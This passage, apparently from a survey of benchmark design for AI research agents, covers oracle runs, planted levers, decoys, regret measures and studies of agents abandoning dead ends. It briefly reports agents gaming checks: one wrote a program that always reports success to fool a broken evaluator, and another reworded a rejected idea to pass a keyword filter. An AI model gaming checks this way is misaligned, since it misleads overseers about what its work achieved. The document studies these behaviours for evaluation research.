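After confirming that the best option works, the designer needs to check whether an agent could carry it out. In an oracle run, the designer tells an agent which option is best and gives it the normal budget. If the agent obtains most of the gain, later agents that miss the option probably failed to choose it, rather than being unable to carry it out. Testing the option by hand shows only that the gain exists. In the speedrunning tasks, for example, human competitors had already achieved the full speed-up, but agents with detailed hints recovered less than half of it.

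To check that an option is a dead end, the designer confines an agent to it for the whole budget. Several attempts by the strongest available agent are better evidence than one attempt by a weak agent. Even then, a failure is harder to interpret than a success, because another part of the project may be hiding the option's benefit.

Alzahrani tested an agent in a simulated market that moves between rising, stagnant and crisis states, which are hidden from the agent. Giving the scenario generator the true state changed the Sharpe ratio by only 0.041 ± 0.153, so improving the agent's detection of market states looked like a dead end. But the generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising and crisis markets. When Alzahrani bypassed it and supplied accurate scenarios, the ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141. Alzahrani therefore calls the value of better detection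 unresolved, because it might help once the generator works.

Some planted options are dead ends for any agent, however capable. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a classification task in which every label is an independent coin flip, so no method can reliably exceed 50% accuracy on new data. An agent can still raise its score on the public test set by fitting that set's labels, so the designers keep a hidden test set on which such gains disappear. Luck can also raise the public score. If the public set has 20 examples, random guessing scores 60% or more about a quarter of the time. The drawback of this design is that few real research directions are provably hopeless.

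### Looking for solutions nobody planned

Before releasing a task, the designer can let strong agents seek the best score by any permitted means and then read the most successful runs, some of which may expose a fault in the evaluator. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to reproduce a program that compares software version numbers. The supplied program was broken and reported success for every comparison the agent tried. The agent noticed this and wrote a program that always reports success. It received full marks because the evaluator checked only for agreement with the broken original.

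Other unplanned solutions are real improvements. Chen, Sun and colleagues looked at submissions from ten AI systems for the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose references had passed every replay. For 384 of these tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the reference, which shows that a reference isn't necessarily an upper limit. But this count uses the best of ten attempts at each task, so it overstates what a single agent can do. On the full GSO benchmark, the highest-scoring of eight systems reached the reference speed on 41% of tasks.

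An agent may also get a good result with an approach other than the planted one. For the 66 tasks where no submission reached the reference speed, Chen, Sun and colleagues compared the type of optimization in the best submission with the type in the reference. In 32 cases the submission improved the code with a different type of optimization, and 11 of those still reached 90% to 100% of the reference speed. A designer who gave credit only for finding the planted lever would count all 11 as failures. A safer method is to measure the gain from the agent's own solution and to revise the answer key if that solution beats the lever.

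### How much there is to gain

An oracle also shows how much better choices could improve the result. Alzahrani defines the best attainable value as

*J*\*(*I*, *A*) = sup<sub>*π* ∈ Π(*I*, *A*)</sub> *J*(*π*)

*I* is the information available, *A* is the set of permitted actions, and Π(*I*, *A*) contains every policy that uses only that information and those actions. *J*(*π*) is the value of policy *π*, and "sup" means the highest value that these policies can reach or approach. Oracle headroom is the amount by which a policy with the hidden information can outperform one without it, under the same constraints and costs.

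In the simulated market, the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios had a Sharpe ratio of 0.78 without any knowledge of the market's state. An oracle that knew the state but could only switch between those two portfolios reached 0.84. Its advantage in paired runs was 0.07 ± 0.08, so it could have been zero. A second oracle, which had the same information but could choose a separate portfolio for each state, reached 1.06, with an advantage of 0.28 ± 0.08 over the fixed mix. The first comparison therefore understated the value of the information because it limited the oracle to two portfolios.

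A planted project can have the same problem. Suppose the planted improvement is a repair to the data loader, but the agent isn't allowed to edit that file. The headroom is zero, even though the bug lowers accuracy by several points. The headroom is also zero if the repair takes 25 training runs and the budget allows only 20. If all agents then score alike, the designer has learned nothing about their judgment.

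### The lever must be detectable but not obvious

Even a valuable option within the agent's reach is a poor test if the agent has no way to recognize it. Suppose one of ten options is worth 10 points and the others are worth nothing. Testing an option takes four runs and the budget is twenty runs, so an agent can test five options. If the agent has no evidence about which option is valuable, it has a 50% chance of finding it and an average payoff of 5 points, so a good result is luck. If a note in the project files recommends the valuable option, any agent that follows the note gets all 10 points without exercising any judgment.

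Now suppose the error logs show that the model fails mainly on long examples, and only three options could affect those examples. An agent that notices this tests those three and always finds the lever, while an agent that picks at random still averages 5 points. Of the three versions, only this one rewards reasoning from evidence.

Oracle headroom is the same in all three versions, because an oracle that knows the payoffs scores 10 in each. The designer therefore also has to estimate *J*\*(*I*, *A*) when *I* contains only what an agent can see or discover within the budget. It is 5 points without a clue and 10 in the other two versions. To rule out an obvious lever, the designer can then check whether a simple rule, such as following the project notes, does equally well. In an open-ended project, the best use of the visible information is hard to calculate, but a designer could have several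 researchers rank the options from the project files alone, then check whether their rankings beat chance.

Decoys need a similar check. The design rules in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived AI assistants, require every decoy to have a concrete attraction, such as the lowest price or highest rating. A designer who can't name one must redesign the decoy. They must also redesign the task if a decoy meets the same requirements as the intended answer, since an agent could then choose it for good reasons.

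*TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) automated the test of detectability for a simulated advertising business. An agent learns that a campaign's performance has changed and uses Python and database queries to find out why. It chooses from twelve answers, such as a product going out of stock, stronger competition in one region, or no real change. For some causes, it must also identify the affected segment, such as mobile users in the United States.

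The simulator first selects a cause, the affected segment, the strength of the effect and how quickly it appears. It then generates daily figures for views, clicks and orders, with seasonal changes and random variation. The agent can query four tables of these figures. Three other tables, hidden from the agent, record the injected cause, the evidence it left in the visible data, and the results of the checks.

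The checking program is given the cause but looks for evidence only in the tables that the agent can read. It first tests whether the expected change is present. If a product is out of stock, the change should appear in the figures for the whole campaign. If the cause is local competition, it should appear in the figures for the affected region. When an effect starts late or builds up slowly, the program also checks the second half of the period on its own, since an average over the whole period could hide the effect. A change within one segment must be at least as large as that segment's ordinary variation over time.

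The program then compares the injected cause with every alternative. It can rule out an alternative that would, for example, affect a different segment or move another measure in the opposite direction. If an alternative fits the data and the program can't rule it out, Sun and colleagues discard the case. They keep a case without an injected cause only if its random variation doesn't resemble the effect of one of the other causes.

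These checks establish that the evidence exists, but not that an agent could reasonably find it. The checking program is told which segment to examine, while the agent may have to search through many. Among 100 unaffected segments, about 16 would deviate by more than one standard deviation in a given direction by chance. Claude Opus 5, the best model that Sun and colleagues tested without extra training, identified both cause and segment in 68% of cases where one attribute defined the segment, but in only 33% where two did. Some failures in the harder cases may reflect poor reasoning, and others may reflect evidence too weak to find without knowing the answer. Running a search program that isn't given the injected cause would help separate the two. *TRACE* also scores only the diagnosis, so a designer who wanted to plant such a cause as a high-value option would still have to measure how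 much repairing it improves the outcome.

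## How is an agent's choice of direction scored?

The main score for an agent's choices is regret, which is the payoff from the best possible use of the budget minus the payoff of the options the agent chose. Designers can also record the share of the budget that went into dead ends, how long the agent took to leave a dead end, and how long it took to first try the high-value option. These four measures are based on how a choice turned out, while other scores are based on what the agent could have known when it chose.

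### Regret

Suppose a project has five options whose gains add up. The agent can see how long each option takes but not how large its gain is, and the gain counts only if the agent finishes the option.

| Option | Payoff | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6 points | 3 days |
| B | +2 points | 2 days |
| C | +1.5 points | 2 days |
| D | 0 | 3 days |
| E | 0 | 2 days |

With 5 days, an oracle that knows the payoffs takes A and B and gets 8 points. An agent that takes D and B gets 2 points, so its regret is 6. An agent that takes A and E gets 6 points, so its regret is 2.

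Regret is easier to interpret alongside the average score from choosing at random. An agent that goes through the options in random order, skipping any that no longer fit, averages about 3.6 points, so the agent that took D and B did worse than chance. With 10 days, the oracle takes A, B and C for 9.5 points, and random order averages 7.6 because there is always time for every option except the last in the order. Random choice gets 45% of the oracle's payoff under the tight budget and 80% under the loose one, which makes poor judgment harder to detect when the budget is loose.

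Random choice can be hard to beat. When Yu and colleagues changed only the rule their system used for choosing plans, random selection did best on two tasks, SECA Hallucination and Gaussian Blur. A designer who reports regret without a random baseline may credit a sophisticated agent for low regret that is due to an easy task.

The value of regret also depends on how the payoffs combine. If only the best single result counted, the agent that took A and E would have no regret. Wang and colleagues use a measure of this kind for their recorded experiments, Regret@3, which is zero if the best candidate is among a model's three picks, however poor the other two are. This suits a project that will adopt one change, but it ignores the two wasted runs.

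Regret also doesn't show why an agent lost points. The agent may never have thought of the lever, or it may have known about the lever and preferred something else. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these losses by calculating the best return available from what the agent had discovered. Suppose an agent with 5 days discovers only B, C and E, and takes B and E for 2 points. Its best choice among those three was B and C, for 3.5 points. Of its regret of 6, it lost 4.5 points by not discovering A and 1.5 by choosing poorly among the options it knew.

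### Allowing for the agent's own ability

These calculations use each option's true payoff, so they assume competent execution. If the designer instead uses the gain that the agent achieved, regret also includes the effect of the agent's coding errors.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, deal with this by building the oracle from the agent's own record. Their tasks are not research projects. Each consists of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and all six draw on one budget. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how much each model used when it had no limit, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that amount. They also ran every problem alone, five times at each of several budget levels, to estimate how often the model solves it at a given expense. The oracle uses these success rates to divide the shared budget in the way that should solve the most problems. A problem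 that the model never solves alone therefore adds nothing to its regret. They report regret as a share of the oracle's score:

gap ratio = (oracle's score − agent's score) / oracle's score

The oracle scored higher in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and access to tools, and tied in the other. Models within two points of each other on a composite of more than fifty benchmarks differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in their gap ratio, so the ratio does not simply measure general ability. The looser budget reduced the ratio in 23 of 36 comparisons, a less consistent effect than the five-option example might suggest. Under the tight budget, models mostly missed solvable problems because they had used up the budget on other problems. Under the looser budget, they more often stopped after partial progress.

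The gap is probably somewhat overstated. Five runs give only a rough success rate, so an oracle that picks the best-looking budget level for each problem will sometimes pick one that did well by luck. Putting six problems in one longer prompt might also make each one harder. Wang, Ma and colleagues checked this for two models by showing all six problems but asking for an answer to only one, and found an average loss of just 1.1 percentage points.

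### Dead-end share and the two timing measures

The dead-end share is the part of the budget that the agent spends on dead ends. The time until the agent leaves a dead end is the budget it spends on that option before giving it up for good. The time until it first tries the lever (option A in the five-option project) is the budget it uses before its first experiment on that option.

| Choices in order | Budget | Payoff | Regret | Dead-end share | Time before A |
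|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 days | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0 days |
| B, A | 5 days | 8 | 0 | 0% | 2 days |
| A, E | 5 days | 6 | 2 | 40% | 0 days |
| B, C | 5 days | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0% | never tried |
| D, B | 5 days | 2 | 6 | 60% | never tried |
| A, B, C, D | 10 days | 9.5 | 0 | 30% | 0 days |

The dead-end share can rank agents wrongly because it counts every useful option the same. The agent that took B and C spent no time on dead ends, yet it did worse than the agent that took A and E and spent 40% of its budget on a dead end. The share also doesn't reflect whether the agent had anything better to do. With a budget of 10 days, an agent that has finished A, B and C loses nothing by spending its last three days on D.

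A short test of a dead end may also be good research. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) analyses 24,008 agent runs on 228 tasks, from a collection published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Runs that produced no measurable improvement used 44.8% of all tokens. The paper argues that these failed runs are useful because they rule out alternatives, but that the effort is wasted when the next agent has no record of them and repeats the work.

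To calculate the share, the designer has to know which option each action served. In the tool-using version of *R³-Bench*, agents must use a free command to announce which problem they are working on, and use it again before they switch. Matching actions to options is harder in a research project, where one training run may test two ideas or improve code that every option needs.

Timing measures show how an agent responds to evidence that its direction is failing. Suppose the first day of work on D shows that it isn't helping. An agent that leaves then has four days left, enough to finish A and end with 6 points. An agent that completes D has time only for a two-day option and gets at most 2 points. The designer has to decide when to start the clock. Starting it when the agent enters the dead end counts time when continuing was reasonable, while starting it when the evidence is sufficient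 requires the designer to specify when that happens. Agents that never leave have no exit time, so the average exit time excludes them and makes the results look better than they are unless the designer also reports how many stayed.

An agent can abandon options quickly and still choose badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that considered six approaches, ruled them all out within fourteen hours, and didn't revise its approach again, though it had 110 hours left. An agent that drops every option after one poor result will leave D early, but it will also drop a lever that starts slowly. The designer can detect this with a matched control in which the same early results come before a success.

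The time until the agent first tries the lever depends partly on luck. In the five-option project, an agent that chooses at random starts with A one time in five. The measure also leaves out what the agent does afterwards. Some *CausalGame* agents tried antenna armour that was close to the best and then submitted a much worse design.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) gives more detail on how agents miss or waste a decisive test. An agent receives the records a real laboratory had at one point in its work and designs further experiments within a budget. A second language-model agent returns readings from the laboratory's full records or from programs fitted to them. The score depends on what the laboratory later found. In one task, a sugar test on oysters reads about 30% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 ruled out the pipettes after a check with water and never tested the one-microlitre transfer,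 which delivered only about 70% of the sample.

Of the 16 runs in which this model scored zero on tasks that need experiments, 12 failed because of an experimental decision. The other four failed because the model misread its results or reported them badly. The model also lost points on 11 key decisions that it had stated in full in its plan. It carried out nine of them as planned and lost the points when it interpreted or reported the results. A measure of when the agent first ran the decisive test would count those nine as successes.

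*FML-bench* includes the area under the curve of the best validation result so far, measured over the whole run, which rewards improving early and keeping the gain. Applied to the running total in the five-option project, this measure gives different scores to two agents with the same regret. The agent that finishes A and then B has 6 points for the last two days, an area of 12. The one that finishes B and then A has 2 points for the last three days, an area of 6. But taking B and then C gives an area of 7.5, more than B and then A, although it ends with 3.5 points instead of 8. After B, the measure therefore favours a quick, small gain over a slower, larger one.

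### Judging a choice by the evidence at the time

All these measures use information that the agent didn't have, so an agent can score badly after a sensible choice or well after a careless one. Suppose the payoffs of A and B are known, but the evidence at the start gives D a 60% chance of being worth 12 points and a 40% chance of being worth nothing. The agent can find out what D is worth only by finishing it. D's expected payoff is 7.2 points, which brings the expected total for D and B to 9.2, compared with 8 for A and B. If D turns out worthless, an agent that chose D and B has a regret of 6, even though it made the better choice on the evidence.

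The designer can separate judgment from luck by averaging over many such projects and splitting regret in two:

regret = (oracle − best policy with the visible evidence) + (best policy with the visible evidence − agent)

In this example the oracle averages 11.6 points, because it takes D only when doing so scores more. The best policy without hidden knowledge averages 9.2. An agent that always takes A and B gets 8. Its average regret relative to the oracle is therefore 3.6 points. Of these, 2.4 come from lacking information that no agent could have had, and only 1.2 from its own choice.

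This works only if the visible evidence is informative and D pays off in about 60% of the projects. If the designer makes every attractive option a dead end, an agent that distrusts anything promising will outscore one that follows the evidence.

In an open-ended project, nobody can calculate the best policy exactly, so a designer may have to judge the agent's reasoning more directly, and the score then depends on how someone reads the log. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured whether models changed strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget. Five of six models worked on more than half of the problems, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 50% on this measure.

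A grader can also score the agent's plan before the agent sees any results. Wan and Zhu's data suggest that a plan is only a rough guide to what the agent will do. Opus 5.5 earned 87% of the available points on decisions that its plan stated in full, but still earned 62% on decisions that the plan didn't mention. Scoring only the plan would have missed many good decisions the model made during the work.

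### Information gain per unit of cost

An experiment can be worth running even when it probably won't improve the result, because it may show the agent where to go next. Expected information gain measures this benefit as the average reduction in uncertainty about competing explanations:

IG(*d*) = *H*(*p*(*h*)) − E<sub>*o*</sub>[*H*(*p*(*h* | *d*, *o*))]

Here *d* is the experiment, *o* is one of its possible results, and *p*(*h*) is the probability of explanation *h*. The entropy *H* measures uncertainty, and is zero when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expectation E<sub>*o*</sub> averages over the possible results.

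Suppose four explanations for a model's poor accuracy are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. One experiment uses 2 units of resources and reliably narrows the four explanations to two. It provides 1 bit of information, or 0.5 bits per unit. Another uses 5 units and identifies the right explanation, so it provides 2 bits, or 0.4 bits per unit. The first experiment is the better one to start with, provided that a similar experiment can then separate the remaining two explanations.

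*BoxingGym* (2025), a set of ten simulated scientific problems, scores agents' experiments by expected information gain. The benchmark compares the agent's experiment with the best of 100 random ones, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). The difference is a form of regret, measured in information instead of points.

The environment by Arxidin and colleagues adds cost and an exact optimum. Each of its 30 synthetic research states allows the 693 designs described earlier, and the score of a complete design that fits the budget *B* is

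*Q*(*d*) = [IG(*d*) / *C*(*d*)] / max<sub>*C*(*d′*) ≤ *B*</sub> [IG(*d′*) / *C*(*d′*)]

where *C* is the cost, which rises with each component removed and each repeat run. More repeats make the result clearer: in the simulation, the parameter that sets the noise falls from 0.87 with two repeats to 0.36 with twelve. In one state with a budget of 8, a design that removed two components and used eight repeats cost 5 units and scored 55.5%. A design that removed all six components and used nine repeats cost 7.75 but scored 94.3%, because the additional information more than made up for the cost.

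When Arxidin and colleagues asked DeepSeek at low reasoning effort for only an action name, it scored 13.4%. It scored 25.4% when they asked for a target but no design, and 76.9% when they asked for a complete design. The rise from 13.4% to 76.9% exaggerates the model's skill, because the fixed procedure mostly chose experiments with only two repeats when given just an action name. A random choice among the designs within the budget would score 44.3%, which is a fairer comparison and still clearly below the model's 76.9%.

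To test whether information per unit of cost agrees with human judgment, Arxidin and colleagues built a second dataset of 60 scenarios from 29 published papers, with four candidate actions per scenario. Eighteen people who said they had graduate research experience each compared pairs of actions in eight scenarios. Within a scenario, the correlation between their ranking and the ranking by information per unit of cost averaged 0.733, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

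This is moderate support at best. On average, only 2.4 people judged each scenario, and four actions can be ranked in few ways. All sessions ran one after another on a single device. Twelve of the eighteen participants finished the 48 comparisons and 12 attention checks in under ten minutes, an average of less than ten seconds per question. The participants' rankings also agreed more closely with those of a panel of six language models (0.824) than with the measure.

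Both parts of the study simulate the outcomes of the proposed experiments instead of running them, and the designers supplied the initial probabilities of the explanations. In a real project the agent would have to estimate those probabilities, and competent researchers might estimate them differently.

An experiment can also provide information without improving the payoff. In the five-option project, an experiment might show conclusively why D fails, but if the agent already plans to take A and B, the result won't change its plan. A designer who cares about the final result should therefore measure how much an experiment is expected to improve the agent's next decisions, which is much harder to calculate in an open-ended project.

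### Exploration and exploitation errors

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps that no reasonable strategy would include, without using payoffs or probabilities. Exploration means looking for new information, and exploitation means acting on what the agent already knows.

The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid whose layout it can't see in advance. Some cells contain tasks, and some tasks require the agent to complete others first, so if it finds one too early, it has to come back later. It succeeds if it completes a final goal task within a step limit of three times the number of accessible cells. The tasks have random four-character names, so the agent can't guess their order from general knowledge.

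At each step, the evaluator lists the productive destinations. A task is ready if the agent knows the task's location and has completed its prerequisites.

| Situation | Productive destinations | How an error counts |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | The ready tasks | Exploitation |
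| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds | Both |

A step is an error if it neither makes progress nor brings the agent closer to any of these destinations. Progress means entering a new cell or completing a ready task. This test alone would miss an agent that walks back and forth between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. When there are several destinations, Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a stale score for the path since the last progress:

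*S* = (|*E*| − |*V*| + 1) + Σ<sub>*e*</sub> max(*m*<sub>*e*</sub> − 2, 0) + Σ<sub>*v*</sub> max(*m*<sub>*v*</sub> − 2, 0)

|*V*| is the number of different cells on the path, and |*E*| is the number of different connections between them that the agent used. The first term counts closed loops. The other two count how often the agent used a connection or visited a cell beyond the second time. A step that raises *S* is an error. An agent may therefore look into a side corridor and return without penalty. If it starts in the middle of a corridor, goes up, returns, goes down and returns again, the last step is an error because it is the third visit to the middle cell.

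The evaluator divides exploration errors by the number of steps at which exploration was possible or necessary, and does the same for exploitation errors. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while the exploitation error rate accounted for 0.6%. The task's design explains part of this difference, since an agent can't reach the goal without first finding the tasks the goal depends on.

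The errors reflect memory as well as judgment. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a running summary of its past observations, its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. The summary contained no new information, so many of the errors probably occurred because the model had lost track of the map. Park and colleagues also caution against ranking agents by error rates alone, because each agent's path determines which situations it meets.

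Applying the measure to research would require defining what counts as getting closer to a result. Repetition can also be useful in research, since a third run of a noisy experiment can make its result more reliable, whereas a third visit to the same grid cell reveals nothing new.

The measure can reveal an agent that goes in circles, but it doesn't account for each destination's value. If the designer treated starting a new option like entering a new cell, an agent that worked through D and then E would make no exploration error, yet it would finish the five-day project with no points and a regret of 8.

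## Do agents leave planted dead ends?

Most agents leave a planted dead end when a better route is easy to find. In an experiment with fictional document collections, eight of nine models changed approach in more than 80% of trials after ten failed searches. Agents do worse when a dead end is hard to rule out, or when it raises a score they can see. Agents looking for flaws in real codebases spent 31% to 52% of their output on decoys. In a set of prediction tasks, more than half of all runs ended with a shortcut that failed on new data.

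### After ten failed searches

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* describes the most tightly controlled of these tests. A program generates small fictional worlds so that a model can't answer from memory. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, typically of 17 or 18 words. In one world, the question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer by showing that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, that Dagny Hollman led the delegation, that she left in 1951 to found an organization in Harrowgate, and that this organization was Cobalt Laboratories. A separate chain of documents runs from the organizing committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics and never connects to the answer. The two chains are hard to tell apart by wording alone.

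The agent can search by keyword, which returns up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full. It has 12 calls in total for both actions. Before it begins, its context contains 0, 2, 5 or 10 searches along the dead chain, written as if the agent had made them, with the results the search tool would have returned. The agent is then told to continue from where it left off and answer the question.

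Ten failed searches also add a lot of text, and a long context might by itself make an agent less flexible. The designers therefore wrote a neutral history for each world. It also has ten searches with three results each, and its length is within 5% of the dead-end history, but it covers unrelated documents. An agent counts as having switched if at least one of its own searches returns mostly documents from the productive route. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>N</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> be the share of worlds in which the agent switches after no history, the neutral history and the ten-step dead-end history. Then

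*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub> = (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>N</sub>) + (*p*<sub>N</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub>)

where *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>N</sub> is the effect of having any long history and *p*<sub>N</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub> is the further effect of the failed work itself. Each model worked through 194 to 200 worlds under all three conditions.

| Model | Switched, no history | Switched, neutral history | Switched, dead-end history | Drop due to failed work (points) |
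|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

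Eight of the nine drops in switching are statistically significant. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, couldn't be tested because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories. For seven of the eight affected models, length alone had no effect, and the failed work lowered switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points. For the eighth, Qwen3-Next, length lowered switching by 13.0 points and the failed work by another 63.5, a total of 76.5, and much of the fall appeared after only two failed steps. More capable models weren't consistently better at leaving dead ends, since Opus 5's switching rate fell more than twice as much as that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

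These figures show whether an agent ever left, but not how much of its budget it used first. A single search counts as a switch, so an agent that leaves on its last call scores the same as one that leaves immediately. Part of the drop may also come from agents that stayed because they were following the instruction to continue. After the dead-end history, "where you left off" is a point on the dead chain, whereas the neutral history has no line of inquiry to resume.

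### Whose failed work it was

One explanation of the sunk-cost effect in people is that feeling responsible for a losing course of action makes it harder to give up. To test whether ownership also matters to agents, the designers turned the failed searches into a list of notes and placed it before the question, labeled either as the agent's own work so far or as a previous assistant's notes. The steps were identical in both versions.

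No model showed a statistically detectable difference. For eight of ten models, the results were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 5 points. Qwen3-Next switched 8.0 points less often when the notes came from someone else, the opposite of what we would expect from a feeling of responsibility, but the result wasn't statistically reliable. Failed work therefore seems to hold agents back because they have the material in front of them, regardless of who is said to have produced it. This is somewhat reassuring for designers who use prewritten histories, although labeling work as the agent's own is a weak substitute for the agent having chosen a direction and worked on it.

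In a further, exploratory arm, agents started with no history and did the failed work themselves. A rigged search tool favoured the dead chain for the first five searches, then returned normal results. Only a switch after the fifth search counted. All ten models took part.

| Model | Runs that reached a normal search | Switched, among those | Switched, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
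| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.0% | 99.4% | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-Next | 12.5% | 96.0% | 12.0% |

Qwen3-Next looks like one of the best models in one column and the worst in another. Only 25 of its 200 runs reached a sixth search, and 24 of those switched. In the 175 that ended earlier, some agents may have accepted an answer from the dead chain, and others may have used up their calls opening documents. Agents that kept searching were probably the least satisfied with what they had found, so their behaviour doesn't show what the rest would have done. Requiring at least six searches before an answer would solve this problem, but it would also hint that there was more to find. This arm also had no neutral version to compare with.

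Opus 5's results are the easiest to interpret because almost all of its runs reached a normal search. It switched in 85.0% of runs, the same rate as after the prewritten history. MiniMax M2.5 was also consistent, and nearly all of its runs switched once they had the chance. For the other models, it is still unclear whether agents are less likely to abandon their own failed work than failed work they inherited.

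### Advising someone else to stop

An agent may fail to leave a dead end because it doesn't realize that the direction is hopeless. *Act As a Real Researcher* tests separately whether agents recognize a dead end. Its benchmark, AARRI-Bench, contains 82 short tasks that researchers wrote by hand, based on mistakes they had seen agents make in their own work. In the dead-end task, a team has been trying to get BERT-base, an older language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative more accurately, but has changed only the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random). The agent summarizes the logs of five runs and recommends, with evidence from the logs, either more tuning or a different approach (the correct answer).

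The main results include this task in the "Mindset" category, where the 16 combinations of current models and agent software each passed between 46.2% and 76.9% of tasks. The category also covers refusing to falsify data and refusing to hide failed experiments, so its score is a poor guide to how well agents recognize dead ends. The dead-end task isn't among the ten on which results varied most between agents, which suggests it does little to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

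The task is easier than the real decision in an important way, because the instructions mention the possibility of stopping. In its own project, an agent would have to think of stopping without being prompted. It would also have to give up something it was working on, whereas here it only writes a report.

AARRI-Bench doesn't use language models as judges, so many of its checks look for particular words. In the task about falsified data, an agent running Kimi-K2.6 left the data alone and explained that changing it would be misconduct, but it failed because its written response contained none of the expected phrases, such as "cannot" or "will not". An agent that recommends stopping in unusual words might fail the dead-end task for the same reason.

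Another AARRI-Bench task is a near counterpart. A model that combines ordinary images with radar scores 41.2 on new regions, against 55.8 for the baseline, which is interpreted in the notes as a sign that the method doesn't help. But the radar part of the network is almost inactive, which suggests faulty preprocessing. The agent has to correct the diagnosis instead of giving up on the idea, so an agent that always recommends stopping would fail. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to serve as matched controls, but together they penalize both persisting with a dead end and abandoning an idea too early.

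In a third task, an agent accepted that an idea was closed and still returned to it. The agent must propose at least seven research directions to a simple program that plays a senior adviser. The program uses keywords to identify and reject proposals in nine categories that the team has already investigated. The agent fails if two of its proposals fall into the same category. Claude Opus 4.7, running in a system called Hermes Agent, failed because it submitted much the same idea twice in different words.

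The same model passed with simpler software, Mini-SWE-Agent, after printing a list of the closed categories. But in that run it also returned to a rejected idea. The adviser had turned down DoRA, a method for adapting a large model with little compute, because the proposal contained the name of a related method, LoRA. The agent noticed this, removed the word and resubmitted DoRA, which the program accepted as new. These are single runs, but they show that an agent can pass a test of giving up rejected ideas by rewording them instead.

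None of this shows whether an agent that gives good advice about stopping would also stop. A designer could test this by showing an agent the logs of a failed project and asking for a recommendation, then giving the same agent the same project with half the budget left, without asking whether to stop. The two remaining studies partly answer this question because they record both what agents wrote about a worthless option and what they did about it.

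### Decoys in real codebases

In the search worlds, an agent that leaves the dead chain soon finds the right one, but a real codebase has dozens of leads, and each takes time to check. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* tested how well five models found genuine flaws in 70 instances from 33 open-source projects. Each instance had two versions, the original code and the same code with five decoy paths added. The instructions, tools and limit of three hours and 300 rounds were the same for both. The outcome was the number of distinct flaws that the agent demonstrated and an automatic check confirmed.

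Agents do abandon some leads. In 300 runs of Qwen3.8-Flash that the designers analysed beforehand, the agent formed an average of 32 suspicions per run, started checking 24 of them, and abandoned 63% of those checks. Checking a suspicion took about eleven times as much effort as forming one, so the main question was which leads the agent spent its time on.

With decoys present, the models confirmed 38.7% to 60.4% fewer genuine flaws. They spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their output tokens on the decoys, and an estimated 32.5% to 49.9% of the running time. The five models ranked in the same order by share spent on decoys and by findings lost, with GLM-5.3 lowest and Qwen3.8-Flash highest. If findings were proportional to the effort left over, GLM-5.3 would have lost about 30.6% of its findings and Qwen3.8-Flash about 51.5%, but each lost 8 to 9 percentage points more. This may be partly because the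 language model that labelled which steps concerned decoys missed some. Decoys may also disrupt the rest of a search in ways that token counts don't measure.

The designers made the decoys very hard to rule out from the code alone, so time spent on them isn't necessarily evidence of poor judgment. A careful human expert might have spent just as long on them. Of the two parts of regret, the part due to lacking information that no agent could have had may account for much of the loss.

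One case looks more like a failure to abandon a dead end. While working on the library libxml2, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote that it suspected a red herring, but it kept returning to the same path and made five unsuccessful attempts to demonstrate a flaw there. It went back because it hadn't settled whether the path was a dead end.

The designers also warned Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys. The share of its tokens spent on decoys fell from about half to about 30%, and it confirmed 37.2% fewer flaws than an agent given the same warning and the original code. But the warning also reduced the number of flaws found in the original code, which contained no decoys, so a more suspicious agent also misses some real flaws.

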